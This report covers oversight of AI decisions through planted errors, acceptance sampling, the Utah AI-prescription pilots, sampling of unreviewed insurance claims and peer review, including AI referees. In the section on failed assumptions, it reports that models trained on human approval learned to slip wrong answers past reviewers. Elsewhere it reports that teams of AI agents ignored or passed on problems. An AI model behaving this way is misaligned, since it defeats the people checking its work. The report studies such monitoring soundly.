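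Accountability can even encourage people to agree with an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research that found these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's answer when she is unsure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person is blamed for an automated system's failure that she had little power to prevent.

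If the insurer reprimands staff for overturning correct decisions but never discovers the errors they approve, each reviewer's safest policy is to approve nearly everything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when an output is approved. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what clinicians need before their judgment can protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Holding clinicians responsible when they lack these mainly determines who gets blamed.

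### Planting known errors

An organization can hold staff accountable for the errors they miss only if it knows about those errors, and one way to ensure this is to plant some. Many countries require airport baggage scanners to project fictitious weapons into the images of real bags. When a screener reports one, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training.

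Planted targets may also improve detection directly by making targets seem less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained one. When they added 50 displays with known answers and told the students the result after each, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms remained rare. Students also searched longer before answering that there was no target, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8 without the added displays.

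But the benefit didn't carry over well between kinds of target. When students searched for two kinds, their improvement on each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that items resembling the frequently planted target drew students' eyes, but the students didn't inspect more items overall. An insurer that plants misread policy limits may therefore get better at finding misread limits without getting better at finding missed exceptions.

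Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In the *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* experiment, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. This risk is smaller if reviewers know that some errors are tests and are told immediately which ones.

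Planted errors are useful for measuring how many errors people catch, even where they don't improve detection. Suppose the insurer adds 20 claims with known wrong decisions to the staff's daily 1,000, and removes them before they take effect. After 30 days, it has 600 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 90 percent to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the insurer plants only errors that its staff have caught before, the catch rate will look too high because those errors are easier to catch. It should also include errors that the staff approved and a blind reviewer later found.

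### Fewer, weightier decisions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This is consistent with people thinking harder about a few important decisions than about many small ones. But rejection rates don't measure how often people catch errors. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers a different approach, and most permission requests are for harmless commands that nobody should reject. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to plant the same danger in a plan and in a permission request and count how often people notice it.

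A larger decision can also contain only so much detail. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all of its changes together. Reviewers can then see how the changes fit together, and they review what the agent did instead of what it planned. The batches have to stay small, because developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues reported that overly large changes already make code review harder. Batch review also happens too late to prevent an action that nobody can undo.

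Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That leaves people with a few important decisions, which they can make well only if they still understand the system. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. At the insurer, blind reviews already provide some of that practice.

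## Sampling and inspection in industrial quality assurance

Factories can make more than inspectors can check, and some tests destroy the product. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, bad bullets might have failed in battle. The military used *acceptance sampling*, which means judging a whole batch by inspecting a random part of it.

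### Fifty-two items from a batch

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. An inspector draws n items at random and accepts the batch if at most k of them are defective. Otherwise she rejects it. The example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* has n = 52 and k = 3. If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of drawing exactly d defective items is

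C(52, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(52 − d)

where C(52, d) is the number of ways to pick d items out of 52. Adding the results for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the chance that the batch passes. The table compares this plan with a stricter one that rejects a batch for a single defect.

| Share of the batch that is defective | Chance of passing, up to 3 defects allowed | Chance of passing, no defects allowed |
|---|---|---|
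| 1% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 2% | 98% | 35% |
| 5% | 74% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 4% | 0.02% |

The chance of rejecting a good batch is the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is the consumer's risk. Quality Magazine credits both terms to the group at Bell Laboratories that included Dodge. The stricter plan rejects almost every batch with 10 percent defects, but it also rejects 41 percent of batches with only 1 percent. A larger sample can reduce both risks.

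The formula doesn't include the size of the batch. As long as the batch is much larger than the sample, 52 items give about the same protection whether they come from 5,000 bullets or 5 million. Sampling therefore eases the volume problem, because a factory can double the size of its batches without giving its inspectors more work, although each decision then affects twice as many bullets.

Sampling removes very few defects, so the benefit depends on what happens to rejected batches. Dodge and Romig designed tables for factories that inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. If that full inspection is perfect, the share of defects in outgoing goods is roughly the share the producer sends times the chance that a batch passes. Under the first plan, this is 3.7 percent when the producer sends 5 percent defects, but it falls to 2.2 percent when the producer sends 10 percent,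 because more batches fail and get a full inspection. The average never exceeds about 3.7 percent, however many defects the producer sends.

The insurer has no such guarantee and would struggle to get one. When a producer sends 10 percent defects, inspectors have to check every item in 78 percent of its batches. If the insurer treated each day's claims as a batch and one batch failed, it would have to hold back thousands of decisions that its staff don't have time to read.

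### Tightening and relaxing inspection

In 1942, Dodge described a system in which inspectors check important characteristics more heavily and inspect less when recent results have been good. A US military standard that many civilian factories adopted turned this idea into fixed rules. Inspection starts at a normal level. If inspectors reject two out of five consecutive batches, they move to a tightened plan, and they return to normal after accepting five in a row. After ten accepted batches and steady production, they can move to a reduced plan with smaller samples, but a single rejection ends the reduced plan.

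Dodge went further in 1955 with skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors skip some batches from a producer with a good record. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) evaluates such plans partly by how long they take to detect a sudden drop in quality. Suppose inspectors open one batch in five at random and use the 52-item plan. If the producer slips to 10 percent defects, they will take an average of 6.4 batches to reject one, compared with 1.3 if they opened every batch. Skipping batches saves labor but lets through about five more bad ones each time quality drops this far.

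These rules also give a producer a financial reason to improve, since rejected batches are expensive. For AI, a contract could give the company that sells the system a similar incentive by making it pay for rejected work.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. In the last, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial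 Prescriptions* (2026) says that the final sample is weekly.)

To advance, the AI needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, the agreement target works like an acceptance plan with n = 100 and k = 5, which allows up to five disagreements in 100 prescriptions. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would endorse 90 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of passing. Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. At exactly 96 percent, the AI would fail by chance about one time in five.

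The pilot resembles the factory rules, but all of Nolla's announced conditions are for moving forward. A factory would also have a rule for returning to full inspection when results got worse.

Agreement is also a weaker measure than counting bullets that fail to fire, because physicians disagree with one another. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how much this can matter. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000, then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals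 that the AI recommended in the first five months. When the first physician didn't approve, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

This system would miss a 95 percent target like Nolla's on the first figure and meet it on the second. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so her review could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also have her review some of the renewals that the first physician had approved.

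*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (May 2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, objects that pilots of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous. That is true, and in the last stage most bad prescriptions will reach patients before any physician sees them. But continuous approval can also protect people poorly. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they were shown. Reviewing one prescription in ten carefully may reveal more about the AI than reviewing all of them hurriedly. Sampling protects fewer individual patients, though, so it suits creams for mild acne better than chemotherapy.

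### What 300 checks can show

Under escalation, 9,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims take effect with no reviewer, and 200 of those decisions are wrong. The insurer doesn't know that number. If specialists check 300 of the 9,000 at random and recognize every error, they should find about seven. The estimated error rate is then about 2.2 percent, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.022 × 0.978 / 300) = 1.7 percentage points

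so the true rate is probably between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. That is 50 to 350 wrong decisions a day. Reading a claim is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 2.8 percent, and this range includes rates on both sides of that threshold. The sample can't settle whether the insurer should hire people to read the other claims. But it would rule out a disaster such as 10 percent of unread decisions being wrong.

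Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. The 300 checks also take time away from other work. If the staff skipped 300 of their 1,000 low-confidence claims to make room for the sample, they would stop about 81 fewer errors there and about six more in the sample. Doing 50 checks a day for six days takes much less time each day, but the result then describes the whole period, and a sudden change could go unnoticed for longer.

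Suppose the specialists find no errors in 300 claims. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, which still allows up to 90 wrong decisions a day. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases: if n checks find no errors, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. By the same rule, if 500 patients go through Utah's acne pilot without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170.

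For very rare disasters, the rule requires more checks than most organizations can carry out. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 claims, specialists would have to check 300,000 claims and find no disaster. At 300 claims a day, this would take nearly three years, and the AI would probably change several times before they finished. Yet with 9,000 claims going unread each day, a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 claims would happen about every 11 days. If the specialists recognized only 70 percent of such disasters, they would have to check about 430,000 claims without finding one.

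They can check fewer claims if they know which kinds can lead to disaster. If the disaster can happen only in cancer claims, and those are 5 percent of the total, a rate of one in 100,000 overall is one in 5,000 among cancer claims. Then 15,000 checks that find no disaster are enough. But if the specialists are wrong about where disasters can happen, the smaller sample may never include one.

### Documents that software set aside

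Lawyers have the same difficulty when a lawsuit involves too many documents to read. Software searches or ranks the documents, and the lawyers read only the ones it selects. They then want to know how many relevant documents are among the ones they didn't read.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured what share of the relevant documents computer searches found in a large corporate lawsuit with almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned each request into a search. The lawyers judged the results and asked for further searches until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. On the 40 requests used for the measurement, they had an average of 20 percent.

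The lawyers could see that about 79 percent of the documents they received were relevant, but they couldn't see which relevant documents were missing. Full-text search works only if the user can guess the words in the documents she wants, so a search for "accident" won't find a letter about "the unfortunate situation last week". When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they found 15.2 percent of the relevant documents, compared with the paralegals' 10.7 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

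The share of relevant documents that a search finds is called recall, and it corresponds to reach in the insurer's case. An insurer that checks only the claims its software escalates could make the same mistake as the lawyers. Its staff would see that nearly a third of those claims are wrong and conclude that the software is good at finding errors. They could draw that conclusion whether the software finds 60 percent of all errors or only 6 percent.

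To estimate recall, Blair and Maron took random samples from the documents that the searches hadn't found. They mixed these into the lawyers' work without identifying them, so that the lawyers couldn't defend their earlier searches. But for most requests, under 2 percent of the collection was relevant, so a sample of manageable size would have contained too few relevant documents for a precise estimate. Suppose a search finds 80 relevant documents and misses 320. A random sample of 500 from the remaining documents would contain about four of the missed ones. Finding four is compatible with anything from about 90 to 820 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere between 9 and 48 percent.

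The researchers therefore sampled from parts of the collection where they expected to find more relevant documents. They did not count any relevant documents elsewhere, so the true recall rate may have been lower than their estimate of 20 percent. The system is four decades old and its recall rate is a poor guide to current software, but the lawyers' confidence remains a useful warning because people still see only what the software selects.

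Later software learned from lawyers' judgments which documents were likely to be relevant, and sampling the discarded pile became a standard check. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early American case in which a judge approved the method, the plan was for lawyers to read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded from a collection of about three million. Judging whether the error rate in such a sample is small requires multiplying it by the size of the pile. If 12 of the 2,399 documents were relevant, the pile would be 99.5 percent clean but would still hold about 15,000 relevant documents. If the lawyers had found 10,000 relevant documents in total, they would have missed more than half.

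### One inspector or two

All of this assumes that inspectors can tell whether an item is defective. Judi See (2015), in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, tested 82 inspectors who check parts for American nuclear weapons. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, slightly above an industry average of 80 percent, but also 35 percent of the good parts. These professionals were looking for eight known kinds of defect in physical objects, so the 90 percent catch rate in the insurance example is optimistic for a task that depends more on judgment.

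Adding a second inspector helps less than it would if the two inspectors' misses were independent, because the defects that the first one misses are mostly the ones that are hard to see. If each inspector misses 15 percent of defects independently, both will miss only 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent. But suppose half of the defects are obvious and inspectors catch 99 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and they catch 71 percent. Each inspector still catches 85 percent overall, but two inspectors together now miss 4.2 percent, nearly twice as many.

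Adding a second inspector also increases false alarms. If either inspector can reject a part, and each wrongly rejects 35 percent of good parts, together they could reject as many as 58 percent of good parts if their mistakes were independent. An attempt to use inspectors' confidence to decide which parts to reinspect did not effectively improve accuracy.

Inspectors may also take less care when they know someone else will check. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming warned in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that two inspections of every item can be less reliable than one, because each inspector relies on the other. AI agents seem to have a similar problem. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents working on software and consulting tasks checked less than single agents did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having the agents criticize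 one another's work didn't reliably help, but putting one of them in charge of safety did.

An insurer that adds a second AI checker should therefore measure how many more errors the two catch together than the first does alone, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. The insurer can make the second checker less reliant on the first by hiding the first's verdict, as in a blind review, but this won't help with errors that are hard for both to catch.

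### Deming's case against relying on inspection

Deming argued that companies should stop depending on inspection to achieve quality and should improve the process that makes the product. By the time an inspector finds a defective item, the company has already paid to make it, and throwing it away does not prevent more defects.

Deming demonstrated this with a box of beads, 20 percent of them red. Volunteers played workers who had to produce white beads, using a paddle that scooped up 50 at a time. Inspectors counted the red ones, and Deming, as the manager, praised workers with few red beads and threatened those with many. Their results varied by chance around an average of about ten red beads, whatever he said. The only way to get fewer was to change what was in the box, which the workers weren't allowed to do.

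The insurer's numbers support Deming's argument. With escalation, 230 errors escape each day. Reviewers who never missed anything would reduce that to 200, and doubling the staff would reduce it only to about 185, because the additional claims they read contain fewer errors. Halving the AI's error rate would reduce it to 115 if reach and the catch rate stayed the same. This may be feasible, since giving an AI the relevant definitions corrected about half of its errors in the contract experiments by Wu and Xiao. Nolla's system in Utah prevents errors in another way. Even if it misjudges a patient, it can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance.

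Another reason to doubt acceptance sampling is mathematical. It can separate good batches from bad ones only when the batches differ by more than chance. In 1943, the statistician Alexander Mood showed that if a stable process makes each item defective with the same independent probability, the number of defects in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. For example, if a machine makes 5 percent defects at random, the 52-item plan will reject 26 percent of its batches, but the unsampled items in those batches will be no worse on average than those in the batches it accepts.

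For a stable process, Deming recommended inspecting everything or nothing. If the reviewer is always right, the dividing line between the two is the same as Chow's threshold, which is 2.5 percent at the insurer. The insurer already follows this rule by reading all the low-confidence claims and none of the others.

But the insurer has to sample the unread claims to know that they are below the line, and it can't assume they will stay there. New drugs appear, policies change, and the AI's supplier updates it. Random checks are worth keeping to test whether the process is still stable, even when catching individual errors wouldn't justify their cost. They would also show the insurer whether an improvement had worked.

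Every item still has to be inspected when a process can't be made good enough and the remaining errors are intolerable. Deming accepted this for complicated computer chips, which manufacturers had to sort into good and bad, and for paperwork in banks and insurance companies. Many uses of AI meet both conditions today. An insurer can give a language model better instructions and documents, but nobody knows how to make one that is never wrong about whether a treatment is necessary. If a refusal could lead to a patient's death, a person should read it before it takes effect, even if nearly all such refusals are right.

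### Where the assumptions fail

Sampling theory assumes random draws. Computers make random selection easier than it was in a warehouse, where an inspector might take the boxes nearest the door. Appeals and complaints aren't random samples, and neither are the corrected claims that produce the selective labels problem. Even a random sample describes only the set of claims it was drawn from. If 300 claims sampled from March contain seven errors and the supplier installs a new model in April, the insurer has to draw a new sample. Copies of one model can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims at once, so a long record of good batches gives less assurance about the next one than it would if each error had its own cause.

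It isn't always clear what unit to sample, either. A batch of bullets divides into individual bullets, but a coding agent's work over a week is a set of changes that depend on one another. A reviewer could sample 50 changes, find each one sound, and miss a conflict between two changes outside the sample. Sampling the code also doesn't show whether anyone understands the whole program, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling research staff's understanding as well.

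The method also assumes that inspectors can recognize a defect. This is easy with a bullet, which either fires or doesn't, but often harder with AI output. Staff who catch 30 percent of errors, as with the gene-therapy claims, would find two of the seven errors in 300 claims and estimate the error rate at 0.7 percent. Reading more claims would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the true rate. Having better specialists check 100 claims for the same money could give a more useful answer.

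Finally, sampling assumes that the producer doesn't adapt to the inspector. Random draws are a good defense against suppliers who cheat by, for example, putting the best items at the top of the crate. The insurer has a similar defense if it chooses its sample after the AI has decided the claims, because the AI then can't take more care over the ones that specialists will read. Random selection doesn't help if the AI has learned what the specialists overlook. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became better at getting wrong answers past reviewers, and those reviewers would tend to miss the errors in a random sample of such answers. If the insurer trains its AI on the verdicts from its random checks, it should keep some checks out of the training and have different specialists do them, since an AI that has learned what one group overlooks may not have learned what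 another does.

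## Editorial and peer review

An editor often has to decide whether to publish work by someone who knows the subject better than she does. Publishers therefore pass a text through several people, each of whom looks for different faults. Random checks don't solve the problem, because the editor could sample a hundred papers and still not recognize the errors in them.

### What each layer checks

At a scientific journal, an editor reads each submission quickly and rejects those that are plainly weak or outside the journal's subject. She sends the rest to referees, usually two or three researchers in the same field. They judge whether the methods are sound, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether anyone has done the work before. Referees normally take the data on trust, so they can miss careful fabrication.

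Newspapers and magazines rarely use referees. Some employ fact-checkers, who check each statement in an article against a document or call the person quoted. Copy editors correct the language and look for contradictions, such as percentages that add up to 110. These jobs take much less knowledge than writing the article did. A checker who knows nothing about tax law can confirm that a professor said what the article reports, but she may not realize that most other tax lawyers disagree with him.

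After publication, readers check the work. Some know more than the author, and they can press for a correction or, if the findings are unreliable, a retraction. This can take years. *The Lancet* published a study in 1998 that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and didn't fully retract it until 2010.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) tested how much referees catch by adding eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sending it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Some reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition made a significant difference. Signing makes reviewers accountable for what they write, so this is more evidence that accountability alone doesn't help people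 find errors.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Each reviewer received three papers with nine major errors apiece, and the average numbers found were 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0. The reviewers caught about 30 percent of the errors, the same rate as the insurer's ordinary staff on gene-therapy claims, although the reviewers were reading work in their own profession.

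Training barely helped peer reviewers. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports a trial in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods and results. Reviewers also miss faults in a paper's main argument. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68 percent of reviewers didn't notice that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

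These counts may understate what referees can do, since a referee who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. If she has a 29 percent chance of spotting each of nine errors, and the chances are independent, she has a 95 percent chance of spotting at least one, which may be enough to reject the paper. But if a paper has only one serious error, she has a 29 percent chance of finding it. Three referees would have a 64 percent chance, or less if the error is hard for all of them to see. Peer review should therefore be better at stopping papers with many errors than at catching a single mistake in a good paper.

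Many mistakes get through peer review. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers about AI. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, an average of more than four per paper, and considered 86 substantive.

### Two committees, one paper

Referees can also disagree about a paper when neither has missed an error. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how often this happens by having two separate committees judge the same randomly chosen papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

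| Year | Papers judged twice | Accepted by only one committee | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 43 (26%) | About half |
| 2021 | 882 | 203 (23%) | 50.6% |

The last two columns differ so much because both committees rejected most of the papers. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of the papers, so their judgments were better than chance but still inconsistent. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and consistency stayed about the same.

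Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48 percent of the answers, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

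The conference's rules give a rough idea of how often such errors were decisive. A paper got in if either committee accepted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. That exception kept out four papers, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So only about 3 percent of the 203 disputes involved a flaw that either committee considered fatal. Most of the rest were probably about merit. But the 3 percent figure leaves out any errors that both committees missed, and the medical experiments suggest there could be many.

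Cortes and Lawrence approached the question through the referees' scores, using the model

score = quality that all referees see + how generous this referee is + this referee's own opinion of the paper

With differences in referees' generosity removed, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from individual opinion. That half reflects more than taste, because a referee who is the only one to notice a broken proof will also give a lower score than the others.

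They also warn that agreement doesn't make a decision correct. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Referees' scores for the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014 had no detectable relationship with citations seven years later, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

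An insurer that gets second opinions would have to make the same distinction. A second reading can fix the mistake when one specialist has overlooked a test result. But if two specialists have read everything and still disagree about whether a treatment was necessary, more reading may not help, and the insurer may need a more precise policy.

### Two newsroom failures

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement with a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The newspaper's editors hadn't reviewed the supplement because it came from an established supplier. The list looked trustworthy, since each invented title had a real novelist's name and a plausible plot. A search for the titles would have revealed the problem in minutes.

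The same month, *Wired* published an article about couples who hold weddings in online games, by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. It later removed the article as an AI fabrication, and *Business Insider* removed essays under the same name. *Wired* said that the pitch had seemed ideal for the magazine, and that it had published the article without a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor. Its staff became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the details needed for payment. An editor then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a person.

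In both cases, the editors had the expertise they needed. They skipped checks that take little knowledge, such as looking up a book or calling a person named in the article, because the text looked like the work of someone who had already done them.

### More papers and reluctant referees

Good writing used to be some evidence of care, in science as well as journalism, because it took time. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites research suggesting that this is changing. More sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of later publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among those written with its help. The researchers also estimate that scientists who adopt AI produce 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts, depending on the field and the individual.

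Journals are receiving many more papers. According to the figures Achim collects, Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024. Springer Nature received 3.1 million, up more than 30 percent. Submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, rose 14 percent to 284,486. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4 to 6 percent a year for much of the twentieth century. The publishers' figures don't show how much of the growth is new research, because a paper rejected by one journal often goes to another and is counted again.

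Referees are also harder to recruit. In data from one large submission system, researchers accepted 43 percent of invitations to review in 2018 but only 22 percent in 2024. An editor who wants three referees therefore has to send about 14 invitations instead of seven. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years of data, so researchers probably agreed to about as many reviews in total as before. The main cause may be that journals are requesting more reviews. The decline began before AI could write papers. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015.

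Some institutions now limit what they will consider. Because AI has made survey articles, which summarize existing research, so easy to write, arXiv's computer science section decided in October 2025 to accept only those that have already passed peer review (Ma, 2026, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*).

### When effort no longer signals quality

Achim offers a mathematical model of what cheap writing does to peer review. Researchers know how good their own ideas are, but the editor doesn't. She sees only the scope of each paper, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is, and uses it to decide how closely referees should examine the paper. The system works as long as

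gain from the review meant for strong work ≤ extra cost of producing a paper of that scope

Suppose a researcher with a weak idea would gain $3,000 if her paper got the close review that ambitious papers get. If expanding the paper would cost her $4,000 worth of time, she submits a modest version, and the editor can distinguish it from stronger work. If AI cuts that cost to $500, she submits the expanded version.

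The editor can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. She can demand even larger papers until they are again too hard to imitate, but then referees have more to check. She can have referees examine large and small papers more equally, which shifts attention from the best work to the weakest. Or she can stop distinguishing between large and small papers altogether.

Achim measures the result as verified knowledge, the scientific value that review is expected to establish. Cheaper production can increase it at first by making more research worth doing. But Achim proves that past some threshold, further cost reductions can't increase the verified knowledge obtained from a given amount of referees' time, and may reduce it, even if the editor chooses the best possible policy. Referees in the model also volunteer less time when each hour contributes less to science, which makes the loss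 larger. Under some additional conditions, the decline never stops. Otherwise it can level off once the editor treats everyone alike.

The decline occurs because the editor can't see the quality of each idea. It doesn't depend on a surge in submissions, since the number of researchers in the model is fixed. If she could see quality, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge or the time referees give. Real editors can partly judge quality, because they also see an author's previous work and can ask for data and code. They could rely more on reputation as effort becomes less informative, but that would make it harder for unknown researchers to get a careful reading.

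Achim also assumes that AI makes writing easier but doesn't save referees any time, which is already only partly true. The model isn't fitted to data, so it doesn't show where the threshold is or whether any journal has crossed it. It does explain why hiring more referees might not be enough. The insurer could have a similar problem if its staff treat a long letter from a doctor as a sign of a serious case. Once AI can write such a letter for any claim, the staff will have to read more letters and will learn less from each.

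The remedies in the model either save referees' time or replace the lost signal:

- Better tools for checking calculations, code and proofs let referees establish more in an hour. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics are the extreme case.
- Early evidence of quality that authors can't fake lets the editor direct attention without demanding larger papers.
- A submission fee that rises with scope makes imitation expensive again. A flat fee discourages some submissions but doesn't help the editor tell the others apart. In a survey of 500 economics journals, 22.6 percent charged a submission fee, and these are typically flat.
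- Researchers could pay for the referees' time they use. But paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward referees for being careful.

Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions so that referees can check one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype. An AI could fill in a plausible blueprint for a bad paper, so the blueprint's value depends on whether referees can spot false links more easily than false paragraphs.

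### AI as a referee

AI reviewers are the most obvious candidate for Achim's better tools, and researchers have now tested them with planted errors too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems found 93, so they missed partly different errors, but running the same model again found nothing new. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

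In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best AI systems found 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. Systems that could look things up or run code did better on some errors. In astrophysics, a system that opened the cited papers found 47 percent of the false claims about them, and no other system found more than 27 percent. Checking claims against their sources, as fact-checkers do, depends less on what the checker already knows.

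These rates are more than twice those of the medical reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, and nobody has given the same papers to both. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and an editor would have to work out which were right. Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms and found a rate below 10 percent for most systems.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human referees on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms, judging whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with evidence. The table averages the results over papers. The top-rated and lowest-rated humans are the referees the scientists considered best and worst on each paper.

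| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. This advantage may come partly from the instructions, which limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human referees made an average of nine and could include minor points. When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they gave it the same level of significance only 60 percent of the time.

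The AI reviewers had different weaknesses from human reviewers. They often treated a field's normal practice as a fault. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing material that the laboratory CERN normally keeps internal. The AI reviewers also complained that something was missing when it was in the paper. But they read the authors' code, which one of the scientists admitted rarely doing because it takes so long.

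An all-AI review panel would lose much of the variety that human referees provide. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two humans. Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46 percent of the points that human referees had made. But 26 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms were new, and 82 percent of those were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should supplement rather than replace human referees, and the results support that for these models, which are about a year old.

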